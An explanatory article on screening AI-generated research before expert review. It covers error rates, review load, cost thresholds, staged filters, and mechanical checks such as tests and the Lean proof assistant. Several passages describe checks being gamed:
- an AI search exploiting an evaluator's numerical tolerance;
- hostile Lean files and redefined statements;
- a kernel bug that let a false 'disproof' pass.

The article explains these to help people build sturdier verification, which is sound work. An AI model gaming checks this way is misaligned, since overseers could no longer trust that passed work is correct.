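# Screening AI-generated research for likely correctness before human review

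## Why machine-made research is screened before people check it

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, propose hypotheses and new materials, design proteins and produce research code. Each output is a candidate until someone has judged it. A candidate is valid if a competent expert, after a full review, would find that it correctly does what its requester asked. In screening, software examines every candidate before the experts do, sends some on to them and discards the rest.

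Machine-made research is screened before people check it because AI systems can produce it cheaply, while checking it takes a lot of expert time. Some of the clearest figures come from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research problems whose solutions the contributing mathematicians know but have never published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four systems ten problems and a limit of 24 hours. The systems returned 39 solutions. Thirty specialists then met at Harvard for two days to grade them, with two or three reading each solution. If all thirty worked both days, grading took sixty expert-days, or about a day and a half per solution. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes one of the four systems, reports a cost of about $350 per problem for an agent that makes many model calls, and about $12 for a single query to OpenAI's GPT-5.5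 Pro. For the third batch, in October 2026, *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that calling a newer OpenAI model, Astra, once per problem cost $36 in total for all ten problems.

The referees also worked under unusually good conditions. No solution ran past twelve pages, the people who wrote the problems had suggested the referees, and the organizers paid each referee some research funding. Most reviewing has none of these advantages. Checking also takes up the time of researchers who use AI in their own work. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic study of peer review, cites a survey of scientists who said AI saved them time. Of these scientists, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking AI outputs.

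arXiv, the server where researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science post papers before peer review, ran into the same problem at scale. On October 1, 2026 it limited every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and that the volunteer moderators had only to restrain the few people far above it. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the next took two. The last of those months also brought almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris called the cap a stopgap. 闻 (2026), reporting for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, pointed out that a rejected paper still uses up one of the two places, because it has already taken a moderator's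 time. Volume rose anyway: Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions for October.

These figures measure volume, not error, and AI may not account for all of the growth. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) tried to estimate how much of it was unusual. Total submissions from January to August rose 26.8 percent over the same months of 2025, while entries on the mathematics list rose 33.5 percent, about 12 percent more than the trends in other fields would have predicted. The share of mathematics authors with five or more submissions in those eight months rose from 2.45 to 3.80 percent. The timing fits the spread of AI tools but does not prove that they are the cause. Whatever the cause, if submissions double and the number of moderators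 stays the same, moderators have half as much time for each paper. A cap is also a very crude filter, because it turns away a submitter's third paper of the month whether the paper is right or wrong.

### From generator to acceptance

A better filter examines the candidate itself, and it is one stage in a chain of four. The generator is the AI system that produces candidates. Its operators choose the problems and how much to spend on each attempt. Spending more does produce more valid results. On the nine problems where *ProofCouncil* compares the $350 agent with the $12 query, the agent solved six and the query solved four, but a third of the expensive attempts were still wrong.

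Candidates then go through a filter, which consists of one or more verifiers and a rule. A verifier is an automatic procedure that examines a candidate and returns a verdict or a score, and the rule converts the verifiers' outputs into "pass" or "reject". Human reviewers read what passes and decide whether it is sound. Final acceptance is slower, and no single person decides it, because other researchers have to understand the result and rely on it.

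Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes that after someone has generated and verified a proof, someone must explain it readably, the community must accept it, and eventually it should enter the textbooks in its proper form. Tao expects a backlog at every stage, and one has already formed in the Erdős problems database, a public collection of mathematical problems. The database holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of them, no expert has volunteered to check the argument, and in several cases the people who submitted the proofs said they were not qualified to check them. Tao thinks automatic filters could save experts' attention, much as plagiarism detection does now, but does not consider passing a filter a substitute for acceptance by the community.

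When a producer of AI-generated research screens its results poorly or not at all, outsiders have to do the checking. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems of First Proof's first batch and at first believed that its proof for problem 2 was likely correct. It concluded that the proof was wrong after the organizers' commentary and further analysis by the community. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites Cohn's warning that producing AI solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift substantial work onto researchers. Checking ten proofs is manageable, but OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 manuscripts.

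### Correct, new, important

A reviewer has to judge whether a candidate result is correct, whether it is new and whether it matters. A correct result may be neither new nor important. Problem 2 of First Proof's second batch was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already published. Three systems solved it, all by translating Schwartz's earlier proof into the new setting, and several of the solutions reused the phrasing and even the labels of that paper without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a human submission of this kind would have been flagged for plagiarism. The proofs were still correct, and the organizers had told referees to give correctness the greatest weight, to assess novelty and exposition separately, and never to rate a comprehensible, correct solution below "minor revisions" because of bad writing or citations.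 *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) likewise separates comprehension, verification and valuation, because a single rating would blur them.

These filters check correctness because experts come closest to agreeing on it, and because there is little point in asking whether a false theorem is original. Even a flawless filter would therefore leave reviewers with true results that nobody wanted. arXiv's complaint was partly about such work, including "thin" papers of narrow scope and "salami" papers that slice one study into several, both of which can be free of errors.

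A check may also test something slightly different from what people wanted to know. This difference is called the specification gap, and every kind of verifier has one. For example, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on ten mathematical results from OpenAI with proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Nobody needs to trust the model that wrote such a proof, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement correctly expresses the open problem.

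### Four outcomes

A filter can pass or reject a candidate, and either decision can be right or wrong. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidates, 50 of which are valid, and a filter sorts them as follows (the counts are invented).

| | Passed to reviewers | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 45 | 5 (false rejections) | 50 |
| Invalid | 190 (false passes) | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

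The base rate is the share of candidates that are valid before any filtering, 50 out of 1,000, or 5 percent. The false-rejection rate is the share of valid candidates that the filter discards, 5 out of 50, or 10 percent. The false-pass rate is the share of invalid candidates that it passes, 190 out of 950, or 20 percent. Many papers report its complement, the true negative rate, which is 80 percent here. Precision is the share of candidates passed on to reviewers that are valid, 45 out of 235, or about 19 percent.

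The filter still passes about four wrong candidates for every right one, but it cuts the review load, the number of candidates reviewers read for each valid one, from twenty to slightly more than five. Precision depends as much on the generator as on the filter. With the same two error rates and a base rate of 50 percent, precision would be about 82 percent, so one project's precision is a poor guide to another's.

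Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a bad way to judge a filter when few candidates are valid. The filter in the table gets 805 of 1,000 verdicts right, while one that rejected everything would get 950 right but find no valid candidates. Valid candidates are typically rare in hard discovery problems, which Nie and colleagues give as a reason to judge filters by their two error rates separately.

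A reviewer who reads a false pass loses time but can correct the mistake. Nobody reads what the filter discards, so a project can lose its best result to a false rejection without learning of it. But a wrong candidate can also be worse than none. In First Proof's third batch, an incorrect solution could score below zero, while a blank page or an acknowledged partial result scored zero.

### Why a cheap check is possible

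Screening is useful because judging a candidate often takes much less work than making one. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number can be beyond any existing computer, but anyone with a laptop can multiply proposed factors together and compare the result with the original number. The general reason, according to Nie and colleagues, is that solving a hard problem means searching among possible approaches, whereas evaluating a candidate means looking at one concrete attempt. A team can therefore generate many attempts, check each with little work, and keep those that pass.

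Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) developed the standard early version of this idea for language models in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They used 8,500 newly written word problems that a bright middle-school student could solve, but that the models of the time often got wrong because one slip ruined the rest of the solution. They trained a generator on the training problems and sampled 100 solutions to each. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right, then trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate from the problem and the written solution how likely the solution was to be correct. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 new solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With enough training data, this improved results about as much as making the model thirty times larger.

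The experiment also pointed to weaknesses in this kind of screening. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse cues rather than thorough checking. Results improved up to about 400 sampled solutions per problem and then declined, apparently because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Some of the training solutions labeled "correct" had reached the right answer by flawed reasoning, so the labels were an imperfect measure of whether a solution was sound.

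Their setting was also easier than research screening because every problem had a known answer and the system always returned its best-scoring solution. A filter for research has to be able to reject every candidate solution to a problem, because they may well all be invalid.

Checking an AI-generated proof can be harder than writing a new one. In *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes receiving a solution to a problem he had posed in 2015 and never managed to solve. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced it in about an hour. The proof ran to more than seven pages of heavy notation. He and a colleague had the AI look for faults and it found none, but he could not keep the argument in his head. He decided it would be easier to prove the result himself, and did so in two pages, with a slightly stronger conclusion. The AI's check may well have been right, but it didn't make the proof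 easier to read.

Gaps in a proof also leave the checker doing the prover's job of supplying the missing steps. First Proof's referees repeatedly found solutions that treated routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest one, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" and sometimes by citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result.

Outside mathematics, checking a result may involve rerunning the analysis, which AI has done badly when it leads the work. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a randomized study of 103 teams that assessed whether published research was reproducible. Human-only teams scored 94 percent, teams with AI assistance 91 percent, and teams led by AI about 37 percent. For a new material, protein or drug, the final test is an experiment, which can take far longer than writing down the design, so a filter has to predict the result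 without running the experiment.

### The order of work

Somebody building a filter has to settle several matters, and the order counts, because each step uses the result of earlier ones.

1. Write down what counts as valid, precisely enough that two experts would usually agree. First Proof's referees had a workable rule for flawed proofs: an error was minor if the referee was confident that a knowledgeable mathematician could fix it and that nobody would need to review the fix.
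2. Have experts label a sample of unfiltered candidates. This gives an estimate of the base rate and a stock of known cases.
3. Decide what share of valid candidates the project can afford to lose in return for less reading.
4. Choose the verifiers. Mechanical checks, whose verdicts follow from fixed rules, come first: proof checkers, test suites, simulations. Language models that judge correctness, and models that predict experimental results, cover what the rules cannot reach.
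5. Set the threshold, the score at which the filter switches from passing to rejecting, on one set of labelled candidates (the calibration set), and measure the error rates on another.
6. Let the generator search for candidates that score well, and have experts look for invalid ones among them.
7. Decide what reviewers will see alongside each passed candidate, and add their verdicts to the labelled stock, together with verdicts on a random sample of what the filter rejected.

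## Weighing wasted reviews against lost discoveries

A stricter filter saves reviewers more time but loses more valid results. Before choosing a threshold, a project has to decide how many valid results it is willing to lose to save a given amount of reading. Two popular scores for classifiers, accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, don't reflect that decision.

### Accuracy and ROC area

When 2 percent of candidates are valid, a filter that rejects everything is 98 percent accurate. Accuracy also treats a lost discovery and a wasted review as equally bad. The review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) explains that accuracy is highest when the threshold is a probability of one half. A filter tuned for accuracy would therefore discard a proof of an important conjecture that had a 40 percent chance of being right.

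The ROC curve does not depend on one threshold. It plots the share of valid candidates that pass against the share of invalid candidates that pass, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen valid candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Nie and colleagues object that this area doesn't describe how a verifier performs when it may lose very few valid candidates. Two invented filters show how much it can hide. Each ranks 1,000 candidates, of which 20 are valid:

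- Filter A puts 18 valid candidates at the top, then all 980 invalid ones, then the last 2 valid ones.
- Filter B puts 98 invalid candidates at the top, then all 20 valid ones, then the other 882 invalid ones.

Filters A and B both have an area of 0.90. If a project is willing to lose one valid candidate in twenty, filter A would not help, because it ranks the nineteenth valid candidate below all 980 invalid ones. With filter B, the project could discard 882 candidates and find all 20 valid ones by reviewing the remaining 118. But a project with time for only 50 reviews should prefer filter A, which would give it 18 valid results, while filter B would give it none.

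When valid cases are rare, researchers often recommend replacing ROC area with the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the share of valid candidates found. Filter A scores about 0.90 on that measure and filter B about 0.09, so a project that cannot lose valid candidates would choose the wrong filter if it relied on this measure. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that correcting any ranking mistake improves ROC area equally, while precision-recall area improves more when the mistake is among high-scoring candidates. Which mistakes matter depends on how the project will use the ranking, not only on how rare valid candidates are.

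Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that ROC area is not misleading, because it measures how well a score separates two groups and was never designed to reflect the consequences of errors. That defence is fair, but they agree that no ROC area is high enough to show that a model is useful. A low area is a good reason to drop a verifier, but a verifier with a high area still needs its error rates checked near the threshold the project would use.

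### Review load

Nie and colleagues derive a formula for the review load from the base rate and the filter's two error rates. Let p be the base rate, TNR the true negative rate and FNR (for "false negative rate") the false-rejection rate. Of all candidates generated, a share p(1 − FNR) are valid and pass, and a share (1 − p)(1 − TNR) are invalid and pass. Dividing everything that passes by the valid part gives:

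review load = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

The 1 in the formula is the valid candidate itself, and the fraction is the number of invalid candidates that come with it. The table applies the formula to 1,000 candidates. Every filter in the table rejects 5 percent of the valid candidates, or 1 of 20 at the lower base rate and 10 of 200 at the higher.

| Share of invalid candidates rejected | Candidates read, base rate 2% | Review load, base rate 2% | Candidates read, base rate 20% | Review load, base rate 20% |
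|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 35.9% | 647 | 34 | 703 | 3.7 |
| 58% | 431 | 23 | 526 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 29 | 1.5 | 198 | 1.04 |

Nie and colleagues measured the two middle rejection rates on solutions to First Proof problems. The lower rate is for repeated votes by a single language model, and the higher is for OSVerify, their method in which a model proposes errors and then checks each one. The sample held only 35 valid and 59 invalid solutions, so a 5 percent limit on losing valid solutions allowed the loss of just one. More than a third of the sample was valid, and nobody knows whether the same rates would hold in a stream where only 2 percent of solutions are valid.

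Rates that low do occur on open problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 722 manuscripts contain 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems, or 9 percent if all are correct. In a study of 700 Erdős problems, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia autonomously solved four open problems, or 0.6 percent. Both rates are per problem, and a system may make many attempts at each one, so the share of valid candidates could be even lower.

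When the base rate is low, raising TNR from 98 to 99 percent helps as much as raising it from 0 to 50 percent, because each change halves the number of invalid candidates that people read. At a base rate of 20 percent, going from 98 to 99 percent hardly matters, because reviewers already read few invalid candidates.

Review load cannot be the only objective, because a filter can lower it by rejecting valid candidates. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compares verifiers that judge whether a cited source supports a claim. One kept 90 percent of the supported claims and rejected 54 percent of the unsupported ones, while another kept 50 percent and rejected 92 percent. If 2 percent of candidates were valid and the same rates applied, reviewers would check about 26 candidates for each valid one with the first verifier and about 9 with the second,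 but the second would reject half of the valid candidates.

### Three objectives

A project that cannot assign a value to a discovery can still decide what share of discoveries it is willing to lose. It caps FNR at that share and, within the cap, rejects as many invalid candidates as possible. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, named after the two statisticians who in 1933 showed how to build the best test under a limit on one kind of error. Nie and colleagues adopt it for screening research. It needs no estimate of the base rate, which is an advantage when the generator or the problems keep changing. It also makes verifiers easy to compare. Among those that meet the same cap, the one that rejects more invalid candidates is better, and if two reject about equally many, the cheaper one is preferable. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics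 (NP-ROC)* (2016) explains that ordinary tuning does not guarantee the cap will hold on future candidates, so meeting it takes statistical care.

A cap on the share of valid results rejected doesn't show how many wasted reviews are needed to meet it. Van Calster and colleagues criticise medical researchers who insist on finding a fixed share of cancers, such as 90 percent, because the number of needless interventions this requires depends on the test and on how common the disease is. The same problem arises in screening research. The voting method rejected 35.9 percent of invalid solutions under a 5 percent cap and 48.8 percent under a 10 percent cap. For 1,000 candidates at a base rate of 2 percent, the tighter cap saves one more valid result but adds 126 wasted reviews. OSVerify rejected 58.0 and 60.8 percent under the same caps, so its tighter cap adds 27 wasted reviews for the extra result.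 At a base rate of 20 percent, it adds only about two per extra result. These figures are rough because the sample contained so few solutions, but a project should calculate its own before it settles on a round number for the cap.

Other projects can get only a fixed number of reviews. First Proof's organizers, for example, had thirty specialists for two days. Such a project can rank the candidates and send reviewers as many from the top as they can read. Only the order of the scores matters, so nobody has to turn them into probabilities. But the false-rejection rate then depends on volume. If the generator produces ten times as many candidates of the same quality, most of the additional valid ones go unread. A poor batch also fills every slot, even if nothing in it deserves a review, so it is sensible to set a minimum score too. If the project can still choose how many reviews to pay for,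 the best number depends on how the probability of being valid changes with rank, as *NOVA* (2026) notes in an analysis of verification budgets.

Minimising expected cost is the most informative objective, but also the most demanding. It suits projects where rough values can be assigned to a valid result, a review and an accepted mistake, and whose scores can be read as probabilities.

### When a review is worth its cost

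Let q be the probability that a particular candidate is valid, V the value of a valid result, c the cost of a review, m the chance that reviewers miss the error in an invalid candidate, and L the harm if they accept it. Passing the candidate always costs c. With probability q the project gains V. With probability (1 − q)m an error gets through and does harm L. Rejecting the candidate costs and gains nothing further, so the filter should pass it when

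qV − c − (1 − q)mL > 0

or, solved for q, when q is greater than (c + mL) / (V + mL).

Suppose checking a proof takes only 1.5 expert-days, roughly what First Proof's referees needed, and a valid proof is worth 100 expert-days to the project. Reviewers miss 5 percent of errors, and each missed error does as much harm as losing 20 expert-days. A candidate is then worth reviewing if its chance of being valid is above (1.5 + 1) / (100 + 1), or about 2.5 percent. If 2 percent of candidates are valid, reading an unscreened one is a slight loss. The filter should be lenient in this case, because merely doubling a candidate's chance of being valid makes it worth reading.

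If the review is instead an experiment that takes 40 expert-days, and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises to 41 percent. The filter should then reject a design with a one-in-three chance of working.

The threshold can rise even further when an error is dangerous, even if review takes little time. If c is again 1.5 expert-days and an accepted mistake does harm equivalent to 5,000 expert-days, because others will build on it or because it concerns a treatment for patients, the threshold is 72 percent. Rejecting more candidates is a poor remedy. If a second reviewer doubles the review time to 3 expert-days but cuts missed errors from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, the threshold drops to 22 percent, and the project can consider many candidates it would otherwise have rejected.

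L can grow the longer an error stays hidden. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the three were withdrawn because of one sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Had the error stayed hidden for a year, it could have spread much further. m grows with the length of what people must check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a reviewer who can check only some of a document's claims. Suppose half of all documents are sound and each of the others contains two false claims. To be 80 percent sure that a document that passes is sound, the reviewer must check 5 claims if it contains 10, or 40 if it contains 80. A reviewer who checked only 5 of the 80 would miss both false claims 88 percent of the time.

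The rule also assumes that reviewers accept every valid candidate. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) cites a journal founded by AI agents in which referees, working from the text alone, flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of 16 corrected ones. If reviewers accept only a share s of valid candidates, sV replaces V. If a flag counts as a rejection, error rates like that journal's raise the threshold in the cheap case from 2.5 to about 18 percent. The sample is small, but it suggests that weak reviewing calls for a stricter filter.

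V is also an average. If nine in ten valid candidates are correct but worthless and the tenth is worth 100, then V is 10 and the cheap-case threshold rises to 23 percent. In Bichler and Gopal's economic model of journals, the value of screening for significance relative to screening for validity rises roughly in proportion to the ratio of valid but marginal submissions to flawed ones.

Few experts can say how many expert-days a theorem is worth, but they may find it easier to say how many wrong proofs they would read to get a right one. An answer of 19 means a proof should have at least a 1 in 20, or 5 percent, chance of being correct to merit review. Medical statisticians use the same method. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent, but not below that. His choice implies that he considers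 a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Experts will disagree. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5 and 40 percent when asked what risk of malignancy would justify advanced surgery for an ovarian tumour. A team can test its filter across the whole range of answers to see whether the choice changes.

Whatever the threshold, q has to be a calibrated probability. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's estimates by 100 would leave its ROC area unchanged. Under the cost rule, the same change would make the filter reject everything.

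The rule leaves out the option of trusting a result without checking it. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) compares ignoring, checking and trusting a paper. If checking always finds an error, and trusting a wrong paper does damage D, then checking is the best choice only when the probability q that the paper is correct lies between c/V and 1 − c/D. With a review cost c of 1.5, a value V of 100 and damage D of 20, the range is 1.5 to 92.5 percent. Above the upper limit, the review costs more than the expected damage it would prevent.

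### Holding a candidate back

A filter can pass a candidate, discard it, or hold it back for repair or another check. In 1970 Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to decide. The literature calls this the "reject option", a confusing name in screening, where rejecting means discarding. Suppose a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1 and holding back carries a penalty of d. If a candidate has probability q of being correct, the better verdict is wrong with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. Holding back has the lower expected penalty when that probability exceeds d. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where d is 0.2, so the classifier outputs yes above 80 percent, outputs no below 20 percent, and holds back in between. If d is more than 0.5, the classifier should never hold back.

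The two screening errors lose different amounts, so the limits for further checking are not symmetrical. Suppose a detailed simulation taking 5 expert-days would settle whether the design of the 40-expert-day experiment works. Discarding a valid design loses 60 expert-days, its value minus the time the experiment takes, while testing an invalid one loses 41. The simulation is worth running when it takes less time than the expected loss from either verdict. This holds when q, the probability that the design is valid, is between 5/60 and 1 − 5/41, or about 8 and 88 percent. Without the simulation, the project would have discarded every design below 41 percent. A less conclusive simulation would be worth running over a narrower range.

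Chow's rule gives the best result only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, set caps on the error rates instead. When the scores of valid and invalid candidates overlap, there may be no single threshold that meets both caps. They prove that the best rule then has two cut-offs and leaves candidates that score between them undecided. On data about criminal reoffending, a standard method that classified everyone and capped one error rate at 25 percent had a rate well above that for the other error. When indecisions were allowed, both rates typically stayed below 25 percent.

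Those rates, however, cover only the cases the classifier decided, so a filter that leaves most candidates undecided can look excellent. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system that rewrites an answer as separate steps, has language models check each step, attempts repairs, and then certifies the answer or declines. On graduate-level science questions, 56 percent of first answers were right, compared with 88 percent of certified ones. But the system certified only 35 percent of attempts. In 300 attempts, that means about 169 correct first answers and only 92 correct certified ones. Whether the higher accuracy is worth having fewer correct answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

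Repairing flawed candidates matters because many of them contain a sound result. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints and found a real mistake in every one, but all the main conclusions survived correction. A filter that could only pass or discard papers would have either sent each one to reviewers with its mistake or discarded it along with its sound result.

But a repaired candidate needs a complete new check. Liu describes an AI-assisted proof in which OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error, which broke the proof. Each round also shows the generator what the filter rejects, so a project should limit the number of rounds.

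### Ordering the stages

Most filters run several checks in sequence, called a cascade. Each check sees only the candidates that passed the previous ones, so the order affects the total cost. If a candidate must pass every check and the checks reject independently, the cost is lowest when the checks run in increasing order of cost per candidate removed. Suppose one check costs $1 and removes 10 percent of candidates, or $10 per removal, and another costs $50 and removes 60 percent, or about $83 per removal. Running the $1 check first costs $46 per candidate on average, and the opposite order costs $50.40.

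A check that takes little effort may still not be worth running if it rejects almost nothing. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a mathematical system in which AI workers reviewed their own submissions and rejected 3 of 831. A fresh verifier then examined 206 of the admitted records, which were not a random sample, and rejected 20. At the workers' rejection rate, self-review reduces the total effort of checking only if it takes less than 1/277 of the effort of all later checks.

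An early screen can save a lot of time when the later automatic checks are slow. Liu estimates that one run of OSVerify takes one to five hours. A single judgment by a language model would be a quick first screen, but Nie and colleagues found that, on the First Proof solutions, either of the two models they tested could keep false rejections within 5 percent this way only by passing everything. No later stage can recover a valid candidate that an early one has discarded, so three stages that each lose 5 percent of the valid candidates they receive lose about 14 percent in total. An early stage should therefore reject only candidates that are almost certainly wrong, such as code that does not compile, and pass on the doubtful cases.

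Each stage should also record why it stopped a candidate. In a diagnostic run of 100 problems, Gupta and colleagues found that 12 ended in execution errors. Of the other 88, 52 never reached a judge because the model that rewrites answers as steps failed to produce a valid version. In the totals, these looked like rejections by the judges, but more lenient judges would not have saved any of them.

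## Checks a computer can run: proof checkers, tests and simulations

A candidate can't pass a mechanical check by being well written. A program that recalculates a number or checks every step of a proof is unaffected by an appeal to "standard arguments" that may fool a tired referee. Mechanical checks also use computer time rather than expert time, so a builder should look for one before turning to language models.

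Mechanical checks still leave a specification gap. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes this as a gap between a researcher's claim and the artefact that a tool runs. For example, a simulation may solve its equations correctly even though the equations describe the real material poorly.

### Scoring a construction

If a paper claims that an object exists, a program can often test the object directly. The Jacobian conjecture held that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant (a measure of how the map stretches volume) is a nonzero constant must be reversible. *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (Monash Lens) describes a three-dimensional counterexample, one of several recent breakthroughs made with language models, that fits in a single post on X. The map's Jacobian determinant is always −2, but the map sends several input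 points to the same output. A computer algebra program can check the counterexample just by calculating the determinant and evaluating the map at those points.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses this kind of check to guide a search. People write an evaluator, a program that scores solutions to a problem. A language model writes short programs that construct solutions, and the evaluator runs them, discards those that crash or break the rules, and scores the rest. The best programs go into the model's prompt for the next round. One of the problems was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each axis, with no three points on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's 2025 successor, also combines model-written programs with evolutionary search and automatic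 evaluators, according to *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026).

A mistake in the evaluator matters more when it guides the search, because the search keeps returning to whatever scores well. Tao described a case from his work with AlphaEvolve in 2025. The problem asked for a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it, and the evaluator accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny numerical error. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points almost on top of each other, so that the differences between their distances fell within the allowed error. Exact arithmetic would have prevented this. Even if a perfect evaluator confirms that 512 points are possible, it cannot rule out 513.

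### Tests and reproduced exploits

The usual check for code is a test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. If the test is right, a failure shows that the program is wrong. A program that passes may still fail on inputs outside the suite. Eigner and colleagues cite a study that made the tests in a standard coding benchmark more thorough and found that a substantial share of the solutions previously counted as correct now failed. A filter should therefore keep some tests hidden from the generator and add new ones over time.

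Fuzzing tools automatically alter existing inputs until something breaks. *who watches the watchers*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes fuzzing a ZIP program that came with formal proofs. A crafted 156-byte file triggered a memory overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language the program was written in, so no proof about the ZIP program could have prevented it. The fuzzer also found that the program's archive parser trusted a size given in the file without checking it, which let an attacker make the program unavailable.

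When the claim being screened is that software has a security flaw, the best check is to run the proposed exploit on a clean copy of the software and see whether it causes a crash or something forbidden. If it does, that is close to conclusive evidence of a flaw. A failed exploit is weaker evidence against one, because the flaw may be real and the exploit badly written, so a filter that rejects every report without a working exploit will lose some valid ones.

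### What Lean checks

For a mathematical argument, the strongest mechanical check is a proof assistant such as Lean. A Lean file contains definitions, theorem statements and proofs. Checking a theorem takes four steps:

1. Lean translates the statement into a fully explicit formula, using the definitions in the file and in any libraries it imports. The main library is mathlib.
2. Programs called tactics fill in routine reasoning and build a proof term, a complete record of the derivation. Tactics can contain mistakes without doing harm, as *From Solvers to Research* explains, because acceptance depends on the next step.
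3. The kernel, a small core program, checks that the proof term follows Lean's logical rules and proves exactly the formula from step 1.
4. A separate command lists the axioms on which the proof relies. Three are standard. Any other assumption also appears in this list, as does a gap, which authors mark with the word "sorry".

The fourth step is easy to forget. The Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, warns that the editor displays check marks beside a theorem even when the theorem relies on an earlier result that has a gap. It also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. Lean is a full programming language, so compiling a file can run arbitrary commands on the reader's computer, and a hostile file could change how Lean interprets the theorem.

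Comparator, a tool from the organization that develops Lean, guards against this. According to Reservoir's page on *Comparator*, it works as follows:

1. The project writes the theorem statement in a "challenge" file, which imports only trusted libraries and leaves the proof blank.
2. Comparator compiles the challenge and the submitted solution in a sandbox that limits what they can change on the computer, and exports both.
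3. It confirms that the solution's theorem is the same as the challenge's, including every definition the statement uses. A solution therefore can't win by redefining "prime".
4. It rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside a permitted list.
5. It replays the exported proof through the kernel. Users can also have it run nanoda, a separately written kernel.

Nobody should compile the solution before running Comparator, since it might tamper with the challenge file.

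Kernels can have bugs too. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted because of a kernel bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The exploit also worked against Comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The nanoda kernel did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit different bugs in the two kernels. A release six days earlier had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect Comparator, according to the notes on *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

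Such cases are rare and rechecking a proof is easy, so a filter should recheck every proof it has accepted whenever Lean fixes a bug of this kind. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) records that on August 2 OpenAI's repository for its ten Lean-certified results still specified Lean 4.32.0, which predates both fixes. Nothing suggests that these proofs exploit either bug.

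### A true theorem that answers another question

Comparator doesn't close the specification gap, because it takes the challenge statement as given. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary library in which "IsPrime" means "prime and greater than 3". There, one can prove that every IsPrime number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, because a prime above 3 is not divisible by 2 or 3 and so can't leave 0, 2, 3 or 4. The kernel would accept the proof, and the theorem is true under that definition.

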